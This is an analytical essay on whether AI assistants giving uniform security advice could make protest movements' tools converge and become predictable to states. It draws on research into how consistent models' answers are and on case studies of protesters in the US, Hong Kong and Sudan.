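# Standardized AI security advice and the predictability of protest movements' defenses

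## The argument in outline

Protest organizers depend on their phones, and governments that want to stop a protest often target those phones first. Organizers have learned from trainers, written guides and each other how to protect themselves. Now they can also ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. If the assistants give nearly everyone the same advice, and nearly everyone follows it, a movement may end up with defenses its opponent can predict.

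Suppose that a government announces the closure of a city's public hospital, and five people who have not met begin to organize against it: a nurse, a student, a bus driver, a priest and a lawyer. On the same evening, each asks an AI assistant how to coordinate safely. Each is advised to use Signal for messages, a VPN (virtual private network, which carries a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere) from the same list of three or four, and the same phone settings, with a long passcode instead of face unlock, location turned off, and messages that delete themselves after a week. The advice is decent, but a police officer who asks the same question gets it too.

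This is an invented case. There seems to be no published audit of what AI models answer when protesters ask about security, so the path from those five conversations to a weaker movement is for now an argument. It has five claims:

1. AI models give similar security advice to different people.
2. People follow the advice.
3. The movement's tools converge as a result, until most members depend on the same few.
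4. The state can foresee which few.
5. The state can exploit this, and do more damage than it could to a movement with scattered tools.

Claim 3 ends in a condition called monoculture, in which most members of a population depend on the same tool or the same source of decisions. Each claim can be false even if the others are true, so doubts about the whole argument add up quickly. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three.

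### Where the chain can break

The premise that AI models give similar security advice has the most direct evidence, but even that evidence is somewhat indirect. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports that GPT 5.5 answered 97.0% of 270 prompts consistently over ten runs and Claude 4.7 answered 92.2% consistently, meaning that each model's ten answers to a prompt mostly supported each other. Two models could both meet that standard and still recommend different apps. *HelpBench* (2026) scores the quality of 18 models' advice, not its uniformity.

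Whether people follow the advice probably varies by movement. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) summarizes a Harvard workshop of scholars, technologists and organizers, who stressed that movements differ in their access to AI, need for it and trust in it. But in the Ash Center's *Using AI Now to Improve Movements Effectiveness*, the activist author reports using AI almost daily for strategy and research, and urges others to start. People who ask AI for advice also don't always follow it. The bus driver may agree with the answer and still stay on WhatsApp because the other drivers are there.

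Tools can also converge without AI. A messenger is useless to someone whose friends don't have it, so groups tend to settle on one anyway, and human advisers already agree on a good deal. Privacy International and Women on Web's *Guide to Digital Privacy for Sexual and Reproductive Justice Activists*, from March 2026, gives Signal and WhatsApp as its examples of well-encrypted messengers and recommends a reputable VPN that keeps no logs. An assistant that repeats this may add only reach and speed. Claim 3 therefore combines two claims, that the tools converge and that AI advice causes them to.

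The easiest claim to accept is that a police officer can predict a protest movement's defenses, since he only has to ask an AI for the same advice. But the prediction may be of little use to him, because he could have learned as much from an app store's download chart, a published guide, or the first phone his colleagues seized.

Most of the disagreement ought to be about exploitation. Cryptographers design their systems to stay secure even when an enemy knows exactly how they work, so knowing that the whole city uses Signal does not let anyone read the messages. But a censor then knows which app to block, and a forger knows which one to imitate.

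Claims 4 and 5 do not depend on AI. When a state blocks the messenger that most of its protesters use, the block harms them whether an AI model or a relative recommended the app. Cases of blocking are therefore evidence for these two claims but have no bearing on those at the start of the argument.

### What the tools protect

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, so the main question about any messenger is who has the key. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipients' devices can read the message, not the company that carries it. *The Secure Messaging App Conundrum* explains this with Alice, who writes to Bob through a company's server, and Eve, who wants to read the message. Eve gains nothing of value even if she takes control of the server, because only scrambled text passes through it.

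Signal encrypts every chat, group and call in this way. As *Using Signal groups for activism* points out, the company has no conversations to hand over when police demand data, which is a large part of why activists recommend Signal to each other. Anyone who holds an unlocked phone can still read the messages on it, and so can an informer invited into the group.

Telegram looks much the same on a screen but works differently. Telegram's *FAQ for the Technically Inclined* describes two layers of encryption. Ordinary "cloud chats" have client-server encryption, which protects messages between the phone and Telegram's servers, where the company can still read them. End-to-end encryption covers voice and video calls and an optional mode called Secret Chats. In *Telegram is not really an encrypted messaging app*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2024) describes the obstacles to using Secret Chats.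 The mode works only between two people. Users must turn it on separately for each conversation, which took Green at least four taps on an iPhone (a reader replied that the Android app offers it more plainly), and the other person has to be online at that moment. Green thinks the cryptography of Secret Chats is quite possibly sound, but suspects that very few people use it. He wrote this in August 2024, and Telegram's own description still had the same two layers in January 2026.

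Journalists constantly blur this distinction. Green complained that nearly every report on the arrest of Telegram's chief executive described the app as encrypted, so an organizer who has heard only that she needs "an encrypted app" could choose either kind. The distinction hardly matters for much of what Telegram does. Its channels broadcast to thousands or millions of subscribers, and police can subscribe to a channel that announces the time of a march. It matters when six subscribers open a group chat to decide which street the march will take. Green compares this to stepping out of a public square for a private talk, but Telegram's group chats are not end-to-end encrypted.

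Even on Signal, encrypting the content of a communication does not eliminate its metadata, such as who contacted whom, when and from where. Green notes that end-to-end encryption does not typically protect metadata, and that virtually every private messenger has this problem to some degree. Someone with a record of who called whom on the night before a strike can identify the strike committee without knowing what its members said.

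A VPN does a different job from a messenger, and people often expect too much of it. In *Choosing the VPN That's Right for You*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, explains that a VPN sends the user's web traffic through an encrypted tunnel to the VPN company's server and from there to its destination, so a website sees the server's address instead of the user's. The VPN company can then see which sites the user visits, and the internet provider no longer can. EFF adds that police can send requests to VPN companies too, and that many of these companies keep as much information as internet providers do. A VPN can get a user past a block on a site or an app, which makes it a type of circumvention tool (software that reaches blocked services), but it does not make anyone anonymous. If all five organizers pick from the same short list, they have moved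 their trust from several internet providers to three or four VPN companies, which may make them much safer or less safe depending on which governments can put pressure on those companies.

Good security advice depends on what trainers call a threat model, a statement of what a person protects, from whom, and what that adversary can do. A nurse who fears her employer has a different threat model from a lawyer whose phone the police may seize. A climate group in Britain, where encryption is legal and digital surveillance of activists has to meet legal thresholds, has a different one from a group whose government can switch off the internet. EFF tells readers that there is "no one-size-fits-all VPN" and refers them to their security plan before they choose. If AI models give similar advice, as is claimed, that would be a fault only when the people asking have different threat models.

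The last basic concept is the single point of failure, a component whose loss stops everything that depends on it. Signal has one by design. *Concealing for Freedom*, a book on encrypted messaging, calls Signal's protocol the field's "best practice" but also describes the service as centralized, with a single server as go-between. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes redundancy, meaning spare copies, which protects against random faults, from diversification, meaning different kinds of system, which protects against an attack that can reach every copy. A second phone with Signal on it is redundancy, which helps an organizer who loses the first phone but is useless if the government blocks Signal.

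### Three harms inside the word "target"

People who worry about monoculture often say that a popular tool makes its users a bigger target. "Target" here covers three different harms, and convergence can increase some while reducing others.

One risk is loss of service, where the state blocks the app or VPN, as governments have done with both Telegram and Signal, and organizers cannot reach each other. Convergence on one tool usually makes this worse, because a single block cuts everyone off at once. But if shopkeepers, schools and government ministries also rely on the app, a block hurts them too. This collateral damage to users and services the state did not mean to hit gives it some reason to hold back. A movement is therefore better off settling on the same messenger as the rest of the country than on one only protesters use.

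When a group loses secrecy, by contrast, its messages still get through, but the wrong people read them, either because an informer has joined or because someone has found a flaw in the software. If everyone uses the same tool, a flaw in it exposes everyone. But if the five organizers choose five different messengers, one or two will probably choose badly, and the group's shared discussions are only as private as the weakest app they pass through. Converging on a good tool can therefore make the average member's messages safer while making the worst case much worse.

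Another problem is exposure, where having the tool marks its owner as a possible protester, even if no one breaks the encryption. A soldier at a checkpoint can see the icon on the phone, or an internet provider can see the connection. *VPN Services*, a university explainer, notes that the provider can see that a customer is using a VPN but not what the customer does through it. Convergence is dangerous here if it gathers protesters on a tool that few other people have, but protective if half the population has the tool, because having it is then no evidence that someone is a protester.

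The same recommendation can protect well against one harm and poorly against another. In a country where few people use Signal, a movement that switches to it together gets excellent protection for its messages, but the state can block the app with little disruption to others, and having it looks suspicious in a search. On WhatsApp, the same people would be harder to block and to pick out. Evidence that convergence worsens one of these three harms is therefore not evidence about the other two.

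### Where the argument comes from

No one seems to have published the whole argument. It has to be assembled from separate literatures, and the closest published statements each cover only part of it.

Chenoweth and colleagues come closest on the state's side. In a passage on using AI to rehearse an opponent's moves, they warn in a parenthesis that authoritarian governments may already be using similar tools to prepare countermeasures, and they advise activists to find out what those governments might be learning. But their subject is strategy, and they do not suggest that movements' security tools are converging. *Every Route at Once*, by micahbornfree, the maker of an activist AI called Outcry, argues that digital tools can force movements into predictable paths that the powerful easily intercept. This is close to claims 3 to 5, applied to tactics. It is also a sales pitch that offers his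 own AI as the remedy. If enough movements connected to it, they would share another source of advice.

Research on computer security links sameness to vulnerability. When Microsoft Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States, Geer and colleagues argued that worms such as Slammer spread so fast because the next computer was very likely to run the same software. A trade association that had spoken against Microsoft during its antitrust case published their report, but says they reached their conclusions independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) extends the point to AI, arguing that software teams become predictable when they use one family of models to build, defend and test their code, and that an attack that works on one model tends to work on related models. Both arguments concern machines with identical flaws, whereas five people who have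 installed the same app still differ in whom they let into the group and what they write there.

The idea that advice can be good for each person who takes it and bad for all of them together comes from economics. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgment or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. They prove that, under two conditions on how the rankings err, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better on average if both used their own judgment. This happens because, with a shared ranking, the firm that picks second gets the runner-up on a list that repeats the first firm's mistakes, whereas a separate ranking would have assessed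 the pool independently. The loss occurs even without a crash or attack. But the result depends on rivalry, since a candidate hired by one firm is unavailable to the other. The theorem does not carry over to organizers who install Signal, because they do not use it up and each new user makes it more useful to the rest.

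## How similar AI models' recommendations are

Two protesters, a nurse and a bus driver, can get the same security advice from AI models in three ways. If both ask ChatGPT the same question, their advice matches when the model gives the same answer each time. If the driver asks Claude instead, their advice matches when the two models recommend the same tools. If the nurse says she is afraid of her employer and the driver says he is afraid of the police, their advice matches when one model recommends the same tools for both threats.

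The most worrying model for a movement is one that disregards what its users, such as a nurse or a driver, have told it. Researchers have measured how similar AI answers are across repeated runs, models and users, but mostly on metaphors, exam questions and business software. The only published figures for security questions seem to cover repeated runs.

### One model, many runs

A chatbot rarely answers the same question in the same words twice, because it picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (June 2026), a group at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether the substance changes too. They started with the English conversations in WildChat, a collection of 3.2 million real conversations with AI chatbots. Two language models, with a third to break ties, classified 14,727 prompts as being about security or privacy. Two researchers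 read through these until they had 30 requests for advice in each of nine categories, or 270 in total. One person wanted the best privacy settings for WhatsApp, and another asked whether a phone can find hidden cameras. The group ran each prompt ten times on each of five models, with default settings, and so collected 2,700 answers per model.

The group compared only the relevant parts of each answer, because whole answers vary in many ways that don't matter. For each prompt, two AI models drafted a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and two researchers edited it. Scoring models then extracted the sentences in each answer that related to the checklist. Another model, trained to judge whether one passage follows logically from another (entailment), compared those sentences in both directions for every pair of answers, or 45 pairs for ten answers. If the average score was above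 0.5, meaning that the answers were more likely to support each other than not, the group counted the prompt as consistently answered.

| Model | Prompts answered consistently | Average quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 97.4% | 6.71 |
| GPT 5.5 | 97.0% | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.4% | 8.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.2% | 8.47 |
| Qwen 3 | 89.6% | 7.90 |

Llama 4 was the most consistent of the five and also the worst, so consistency clearly doesn't require good advice.

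These percentages measure agreement about tools less well than they seem to. In an appendix, the group prints two answers to a request for the best software for "bug bounties", rewards that companies pay to people who report security flaws. The example comes from outside the 270 prompts, and the group labels the pair inconsistent because the answers differ in how specific they are. But one answer lists 15 tools, the other lists 17, and 11 appear in both. Two answers can also name different tools and still count as consistent. If one recommended Signal and the other WhatsApp, but their other sentences agreed, the average could easily stay above 0.5.

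The Carnegie Mellon group worries that conflicting advice confuses people, who may then protect themselves less. When Claude was asked in separate runs whether HTTPS (the padlock in a browser) makes a site safe, one answer listed two things that HTTPS guarantees and another explicitly listed only one. Both answers scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality. For the group, 97% is good news, but for someone who worries about monoculture it is a warning. Both can be right, because the nurse is better off with a model that doesn't contradict itself, even if everyone in the movement then gets the same advice.

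The study has other limits as a guide to protest advice. It covers only single messages in English, whereas an organizer would probably ask follow-up questions. WildChat's users reached the chatbot through Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, so they probably know more about technology than a priest or a bus driver. The group also did not check whether different models recommend the same tools.

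One of its sample checklists covers a user who wants to hide a small computer that holds passwords and cryptocurrency wallets in case the police raid his house. According to the checklist, a model should refuse to help with the hiding and suggest lawful ways to protect the data, including strong encryption. Models might respond the same way to a protester who mentions the police. If they consistently refused, their responses would be similar in a sense, but they would not be steering anyone toward a tool.

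### Different models, one question

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues argue that models from different companies have become strikingly alike. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as one for a motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They report 25 of the models in detail. To compare answers, they turned each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, where 1 is a perfect match.

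In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote exactly the same motto. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and plotted the answers, a large group described time as a river and a smaller group described it as a weaver.

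In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed both the comparison used to interpret the similarity scores and the two groups. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with those of randomly paired answers to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a length, so they would score far higher than that even if humans had written them. (The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.) Schaeffer and colleagues measured the similarity of answers to the same request that express different ideas, as when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. The typical score for such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

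Much, but not all, of the measured similarity therefore comes from the responses answering the same question. In the original study, pairs of responses to the same request scored above 0.8 in similarity two to three times as often as pairs expressing different ideas did in the re-examination.

To check the two groups, Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read each metaphor and note what it compared time to. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver. Sculptors and pickpockets were more common than weavers, and many other comparisons, such as fires, trains and glaciers, were rarer. The shares overlap because some answers offered several metaphors. Of 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving.

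Much of the variety also came from five models that tended to list several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the river's share rose to 85.1%. An assistant may behave similarly when it recommends messaging apps, listing six if the question is open and naming the same one nearly every time if the user asks it to choose.

Neither study has a human baseline, so it is still unclear whether models' answers are less varied than people's. People, too, have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid human writers but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. There is no human baseline for security advice either.

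### Lists that never repeat

Asking an AI model for a good messaging app is more like asking it for good headphones than for a metaphor, and studies of product recommendations seem at first to show that the answers vary widely. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, a market research firm, and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe, a startup that tracks brands in AI answers, had 600 volunteers put 12 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI, for a total of 2,961 runs, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports that the chance of getting the same list of brands twice was under 1 in 100, and about 1 in 1,000 for the same list in the same order.

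Models from different companies also pick different brands. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) gave 215 shopping prompts to OpenAI and Anthropic models. They measured overlap as the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists of four brands that share two have an overlap of 2/6, or 0.33. The overlap between the two companies' models averaged 0.35, compared with 0.50 to 0.61 when they asked the same model again on the same day.

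All five organizers could still hear about the same tool, even though these numbers seem to suggest that they would scatter across many. Suppose one model answers every question about messengers by naming Signal and four others picked at random from a list of ten. Suppose a second model has no favorite and names any five from a pool of ten that includes Signal.

| | Signal always, plus four of ten others | Any five of ten |
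|---|---|---|
| Chance that two lists are identical | 1 in 210 | 1 in 252 |
| Average overlap of two lists | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Share of lists that name Signal | 100% | 50% |

The first model recommends Signal to every member of the movement and the second to half of them, but measuring only repetition and overlap would hardly distinguish the two. To tell which kind of model protesters are using, researchers have to count how often it recommends each tool.

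Studies of how consistent AI recommendations are have had mixed results. In the SparkToro and Gumshoe test, some hospitals, agencies and consumer brands appeared in 60% to 90% of the answers to a given kind of question. Answers varied less for small markets than for large ones, which suggests that recommendations for encrypted messengers, of which there are perhaps a dozen, would vary less than those for novels. The volunteers also wrote hundreds of their own prompts about headphones. Hardly any were alike, but most of the time the answers still included Bose, Sony, Apple and Sennheiser. The five organizers could therefore get the same recommendations even if they worded their questions differently.

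But AI models do not always recommend the best-known brands. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) reports that leading brands came up in 77% of relevant queries, but that the models recommended them in only 25% to 41% of those cases. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) compares the top brand that three AI systems gave for each query. For most types of query, all three gave the same brand 60% to 64% of the time, but when the query described a problem to solve, they did so only 42% of the time (with a margin of error from 29% to 56%). A protester is more likely to describe a problem than to ask for the best encrypted messenger, so the 42% figure may be the better guide.

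Nearly everyone involved in this research has a commercial interest in it. Jack and his co-authors all work at Unusual, and their papers advise brands on "marketing to AI". If every model and every type of customer needs separate attention, brands need more of that advice. Gumshoe has an interest in showing that something about AI answers is stable enough to track, although its test with SparkToro also found that a brand's position in the list is mostly random, which weakens the case for selling rankings. Search Engine Land belongs to Semrush, which also tracks brands in AI answers. Communicate Online's *AI brand recommendations vary, marketers warned on tracking tools* points out that the SparkToro and Gumshoe test has had no peer review. The basic result, that lists vary but some names recur, is still fairly believable because anyone can check it by asking ChatGPT to recommend headphones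 a few times.

Jack and colleagues also claim that models from rival companies fail to recommend brands for the same reason. When neither company's models recommended a brand, the two agreed 95.1% of the time on where it had dropped out. That is only slightly more than the 93.0% expected by chance, because in nearly all failures the brand had never come up at all. Such omissions could still matter to movements, since a messaging app that is popular in one country and obscure elsewhere could easily be missing from both companies' answers.

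### One model, different users

A good adviser would give the nurse and the driver different advice. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) added a sentence about the user to the start of each prompt to test whether models do the same. They invented ten customers, including the founder of a small American startup, a London business owner and a finance manager in Germany, and asked the same eight questions about products ten times for each customer.

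Two sets of answers overlapped by 0.42 to 0.51 when the customer stayed the same, but only by 0.22 to 0.35 when the customer changed. The models were evidently using what the customers told them, and some of the changes were sensible. For example, they recommended BrightPay, which makes payroll software for the British market, to a British customer and lexoffice to a German one.

Mid-market brands changed the most. Up to 75% of them were replaced when the customer changed, compared with only 20% to 29% of the market leaders. If messengers work the same way, the nurse might get different third and fourth suggestions after telling an assistant about her employer, but Signal would stay at the top. That may be fine, because Signal suits many threat models, but recommending it first would be a failure if the user had just said that her government blocks it.

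This was a small test, in English, on a single day, with smaller models than the companies' best. The customers also said who they were. Protesters have to decide how much to tell an AI company about where they live and whom they fear, and those who don't share these details will get generic advice.

### Why models agree

One likely cause of agreement is that models draw on the same sources. The number of good guides to protest security is limited, and a model can get information from them both in training and when it searches the web to answer a question. How much models rely on each differs between companies. In Jack and colleagues' comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic, between 43% and 52% of the brands that Claude recommended did not appear in its search results, which suggests that they came from training. For OpenAI's models, the share was 8% to 29%. A model that relies more on training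 and one that relies more on search can still agree if the information in both cases comes from EFF's guides.

Models may also give similar answers because companies share data sources or train on text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues suspect this but cannot confirm it, because the companies keep the details secret. Training methods may narrow the answers further. After a model has learned to predict text, companies usually adjust it toward answers that human raters prefer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which models adjusted this way gave less varied answers. The same lack of variety makes the passwords that AI models write predictable.

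The most innocent explanation for similar recommendations is that experts agree and the models have learned the experts' views. Signal's encryption is good, for example, so it would not be suspicious if every model recommended it.

One way to separate expert consensus from shared habits is to compare models' wrong answers. If models agreed only because they were correct, their mistakes should match only by chance. Kim and colleagues tested this on two large sets of multiple-choice exam results. In one, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same answer a third of the time if they chose at random. They actually did so 60% of the time. In the other set, with 349 models, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

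Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Competition between AI companies may therefore not keep advice as diverse as some people hope, because most people use the accurate models.

The result has a weakness similar to the one Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Artificial Hivemind*. Exam writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, so people who get a question wrong also tend to pick the same one. Random choice is therefore too low a baseline, and some of the models' agreement is probably due to tricky questions. That explanation is less convincing for a pair like Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

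They also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of the applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, almost every applicant would get an interview. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen AI model to rank the applicants, about 20% got no interviews. Some of these people were presumably bad candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, but the result still suggests that 20 employers using a mix of models get far fewer than 20 independent opinions. The same may be true of organizers who check ChatGPT's advice by asking Claude.

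Shared mistakes are the worrying case for security advice. Suppose an app was a good choice until its owners changed a setting last spring, or a VPN works everywhere except in the user's country. A model that relies on older guides will get this wrong, and other models that learned from the same guides probably will too.

### An audit of protest advice

All of this evidence is indirect. Someone could get direct evidence without much difficulty by asking the assistants the same questions protesters ask and counting the tools named in the answers.

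The questions should come from organizers, in their own words, and most should describe a problem without naming a tool, such as how to plan a strike without the employer finding out. Ten of them would be a reasonable start. The audit should cover several countries where English is not the main language, and they should differ in what they block and in how they treat people caught with a VPN. With six countries and five assistants, each question would go in three ways:

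- in English, with no information about the user;
- in English, with the country and what the user is afraid of;
- in the country's main language, with the same information.

Comparing the first two versions would show whether the assistant adapts to the user's situation, and comparing the last two would show whether the language affects the answers. At 50 runs per version, this comes to 32,500 answers, slightly fewer than the 37,000 runs in *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*. Fifty runs of one question are enough to estimate the share of answers that mention a tool to within about 14 percentage points, which is close enough to distinguish an app that appears in half of the answers from one that appears in nearly all.

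For each answer, the auditors should record every tool it names, which one it recommends first, which ones it warns against, and whether the assistant refused to help. The main result would be the share of answers that name each tool, calculated separately for each country and assistant. Some runs should go through the apps that ordinary people use. Most researchers send their questions directly to the models, as software developers do, and Fishkin lists as an open question whether these answers match what real users see.

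The audit also needs a human baseline, which *Artificial Hivemind* lacked. Digital-security trainers in each country should answer the same questions, preferably in person so that they can't use ChatGPT. If the assistants and the local trainers both name Signal first in 90% of their answers, the models are repeating an existing consensus. If the assistants still name Signal first in a country where it is blocked and most trainers have switched to something else, they are giving the same advice to people whose situations call for different advice.

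## How advice turns into the tools a movement uses

Activists shared security advice long before ChatGPT existed, and by the summer of 2020 American newspapers, civil rights groups and sellers of signal-blocking phone pouches were publishing it too. If AI models now make movements' defenses more alike, they are adding to a convergence that had already begun. How much they add depends on how advice leads people to adopt tools. Studies of protesters in the United States, Hong Kong and Sudan suggest that people mostly use the tools their group uses, and that groups often choose those tools for reasons that guides don't mention.

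### What people advised in 2020

Wade, Brubaker and Fiesler (2021), in *Protest Privacy Recommendations*, searched Google and YouTube in June 2020 for advice on avoiding surveillance at Black Lives Matter protests. They kept 27 publications, from outlets such as Wired, Amnesty International and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Of these, 22 made recommendations, which the researchers sorted into 30 types. These were the most common:

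| Recommendation | Share of the 22 publications |
|---|---|
| Turn off fingerprint and face unlock | 63.6% |
| Use encrypted messages and calls | 59.1% |
| Use a complicated password | 50% |
| Use airplane mode | 50% |
| Leave the phone at home | 45.5% |
| Turn off location | 45.5% |
| Manage metadata | 31.8% |

The advice was less uniform than the list makes it look. Eight of the 22 publications left out even the most common recommendation, and very few gave reasons for their advice. Two protesters who each read one article could easily have adopted different habits.

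Wade and colleagues counted practices rather than brands, but in other guides Signal is the obvious favorite among messengers. *Protesting 101*, from the American civil rights organization NAACP, starts with installing Signal. OSROC Collective's *A Guide to On/Offline Protester Privacy*, which gathers advice from Black Lives Matter guides and Black users' tweets, puts Signal first for communication and planning. In *The Global Protest Guide*, from the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, Signal is the "most widely recommended option". One exception is Valens's *Protesting for Black Lives Matter?*, which also names Dust, Wire and Keybase.

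Much of this advice never reached the protesters, so their practices converged less than the advice did. Boyd and colleagues (2021) collected 41 safety guides from the same spring, found 13 classes of digital advice in them, and surveyed 167 protesters. Most knew and followed some of the advice, such as choosing a strong passcode. But many didn't know to use an end-to-end encrypted messenger or turn off fingerprint and face unlock, the two most common recommendations in Wade and colleagues' sample.

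An AI assistant could close that gap, because someone who would never look for a protest guide might ask ChatGPT what to bring to a march and get the whole list at once.

AI advice can also reach people who never open a chatbot. ReconcilingWorks, an American Lutheran group that campaigns for LGBTQ inclusion, published *Digital Safety Practices for Protesters* in 2025. The guide credits the ACLU and other experts, but the addresses of all 11 pages it links to contain a tag that ChatGPT adds to links in its answers, so someone probably compiled it with ChatGPT's help. The guide includes all seven of the common recommendations from 2020, and Signal is the only messenger it names. Two of its links lead to articles in Wired and The Verge that were in Wade and colleagues' sample five years earlier.

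A volunteer with a search engine might well have produced the same guide, so it is weak evidence that AI changed anyone's advice. It is better evidence of how an assistant's advice can reach an organization's members. One person asks the assistant, the organization puts its name on the answer, and the members follow it because they trust the organization.

### Why Hong Kong chose Telegram

Expert advice did not decide which messenger Hong Kong's protesters used. If it had, they would probably have used Signal. Albrecht, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests*, interviewed 11 people who had taken part in the protests that began in 2019 against an extradition bill. All 11 used Telegram and most also used WhatsApp. Several brought up Signal themselves, but mainly to explain why they didn't use it.

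Telegram appealed to protesters in Hong Kong because many people there already had it, it could hold both very large and very small groups, and protesters believed it was the most secure messenger available. That belief was partly wrong. One participant thought users could turn on end-to-end encryption in Telegram's group chats, which they can't.

The objections to Signal made more sense. At the time, protesters who covered their faces at demonstrations had to share their phone numbers to use it together. (Signal has since added usernames, which let people connect without sharing numbers.) Telegram let users hide their numbers from other members, although that protection had a weakness. Protesters also wanted an administrator who could delete everyone's messages. When a member was arrested, the administrator would remove that person from the group and try to wipe the chat from the seized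 phone before the police read it. Signal offered only messages that disappeared on a timer.

Albrecht and colleagues point out that this works only while the seized phone stays connected and keeps processing deletion requests, and that the police are likely to catch on as more groups do it. Even so, the protesters had a threat model. They feared arrest and identification more than Telegram reading their chats, since the company's servers were beyond the reach of the Hong Kong police. An assistant that recommended Signal for its encryption would have been addressing a slightly different concern from theirs.

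Protesters used large and small chat groups for different purposes. The large Telegram groups had 2,000, 20,000 or even 50,000 members, and everyone interviewed assumed that police officers were among them. Protesters used these groups for news and for quick votes on where to go next, which could draw several thousand responses. The small groups had five to 30 members, most of whom had met at protests, and a newcomer might have to turn up for weeks or months before being let in. One participant had a Telegram group of 26 people and a WhatsApp group for the six who had met first.

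The movement depended heavily on the people who ran its groups, although it described itself as leaderless. Public transport had become dangerous for protesters, so volunteers drove them to and from protests. Drivers sent their license details to a group's administrators, who checked the details and matched each driver with a protester. The protester saw only a license number. Undercover officers still got through by posing as drivers, and some protesters were arrested as a result. Most groups had several administrators, so that if the police caught one, the others could take away that person's powers.

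A state that wants to disrupt such a movement may gain more from finding the administrators than from learning which app they use. Administrators also have more influence than other members over the choice of app, because anyone who wants to join a group has to install the app it uses.

The sample of eleven people is small and skewed. Albrecht and colleagues contacted more than 60 people, at a time when a new national security law made it risky to talk to foreigners. The most cautious protesters probably refused, and they are also most likely to have used Signal. However, press reports from the time also indicate that Telegram dominated.

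Secondhand accounts of which tools protesters use may also be unreliable. In the interviews, participants who had stayed away from the front line thought Signal and Bridgefy, an app that passes messages between nearby phones, were more widely used than front-line protesters' own accounts suggested. No one interviewed had got Bridgefy to work. Albrecht and colleagues connect the mistake to news coverage of these apps. AI models are trained on the same coverage, so they may make the same mistake.

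### Sudan's narrower choices

In Sudan, two governments had restricted activists' choice of tools before anyone gave advice. For *Defensive Technology Use by Political Activists During the Sudanese Revolution*, Daffalla, Simko and colleagues interviewed 13 activists about the 2018–2019 uprising that ended President Omar al-Bashir's nearly 30 years in power.

The first restrictions came from the United States. Because of American sanctions, iPhone owners in Sudan couldn't open Apple's app store without a VPN, and no one could pay for an app directly. Some people had the shop that sold them their phone install their apps, and so shared the shop's Apple account. Twitter didn't send login codes to Sudanese numbers, so activists borrowed the numbers of friends and relatives abroad.

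The Sudanese government then blocked Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and WhatsApp in December 2018. Seven of the activists turned to VPNs, and five mentioned people adopting Telegram because it still worked. Daffalla and colleagues note that a government could use selective blocking to push activists toward an app it can watch more easily, though they have no proof that Sudan's did. VPNs sometimes stopped working too, and an activist with technical training believed that the government blocked each one after it became popular. If so, each new recommendation of a VPN helped get it blocked sooner.

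In June 2019 the authorities cut off mobile internet for five weeks. Six of the 13 activists tried apps such as FireChat or Bridgefy but gave up because too few people had them and the rest could no longer download them. Eleven fell back on phone calls and text messages, although 12 thought the government could monitor both.

Phone searches are the clearest example of how advice can fail outside the country it was written for. American guides recommend a passcode over a fingerprint because American law gives most people some protection against having to reveal it. In Sudan, officers demanded the passcode, and activists feared torture if they refused. They prepared for the police to read their phones by deleting chats, setting up decoy accounts and giving their contacts false names. One used a picture of the president as wallpaper. Another was confident enough in these preparations to write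 the passcode down for the police, who kept the phone for seven days and never found proof of activism.

Activists could also confuse apps with similar names. Four participants had heard of Signal, but at least one of them meant Signal Offline Messenger, an unrelated app with a reputation for bugs. Someone abroad who advised Sudanese activists to "use Signal" may have sent some of them to the wrong app.

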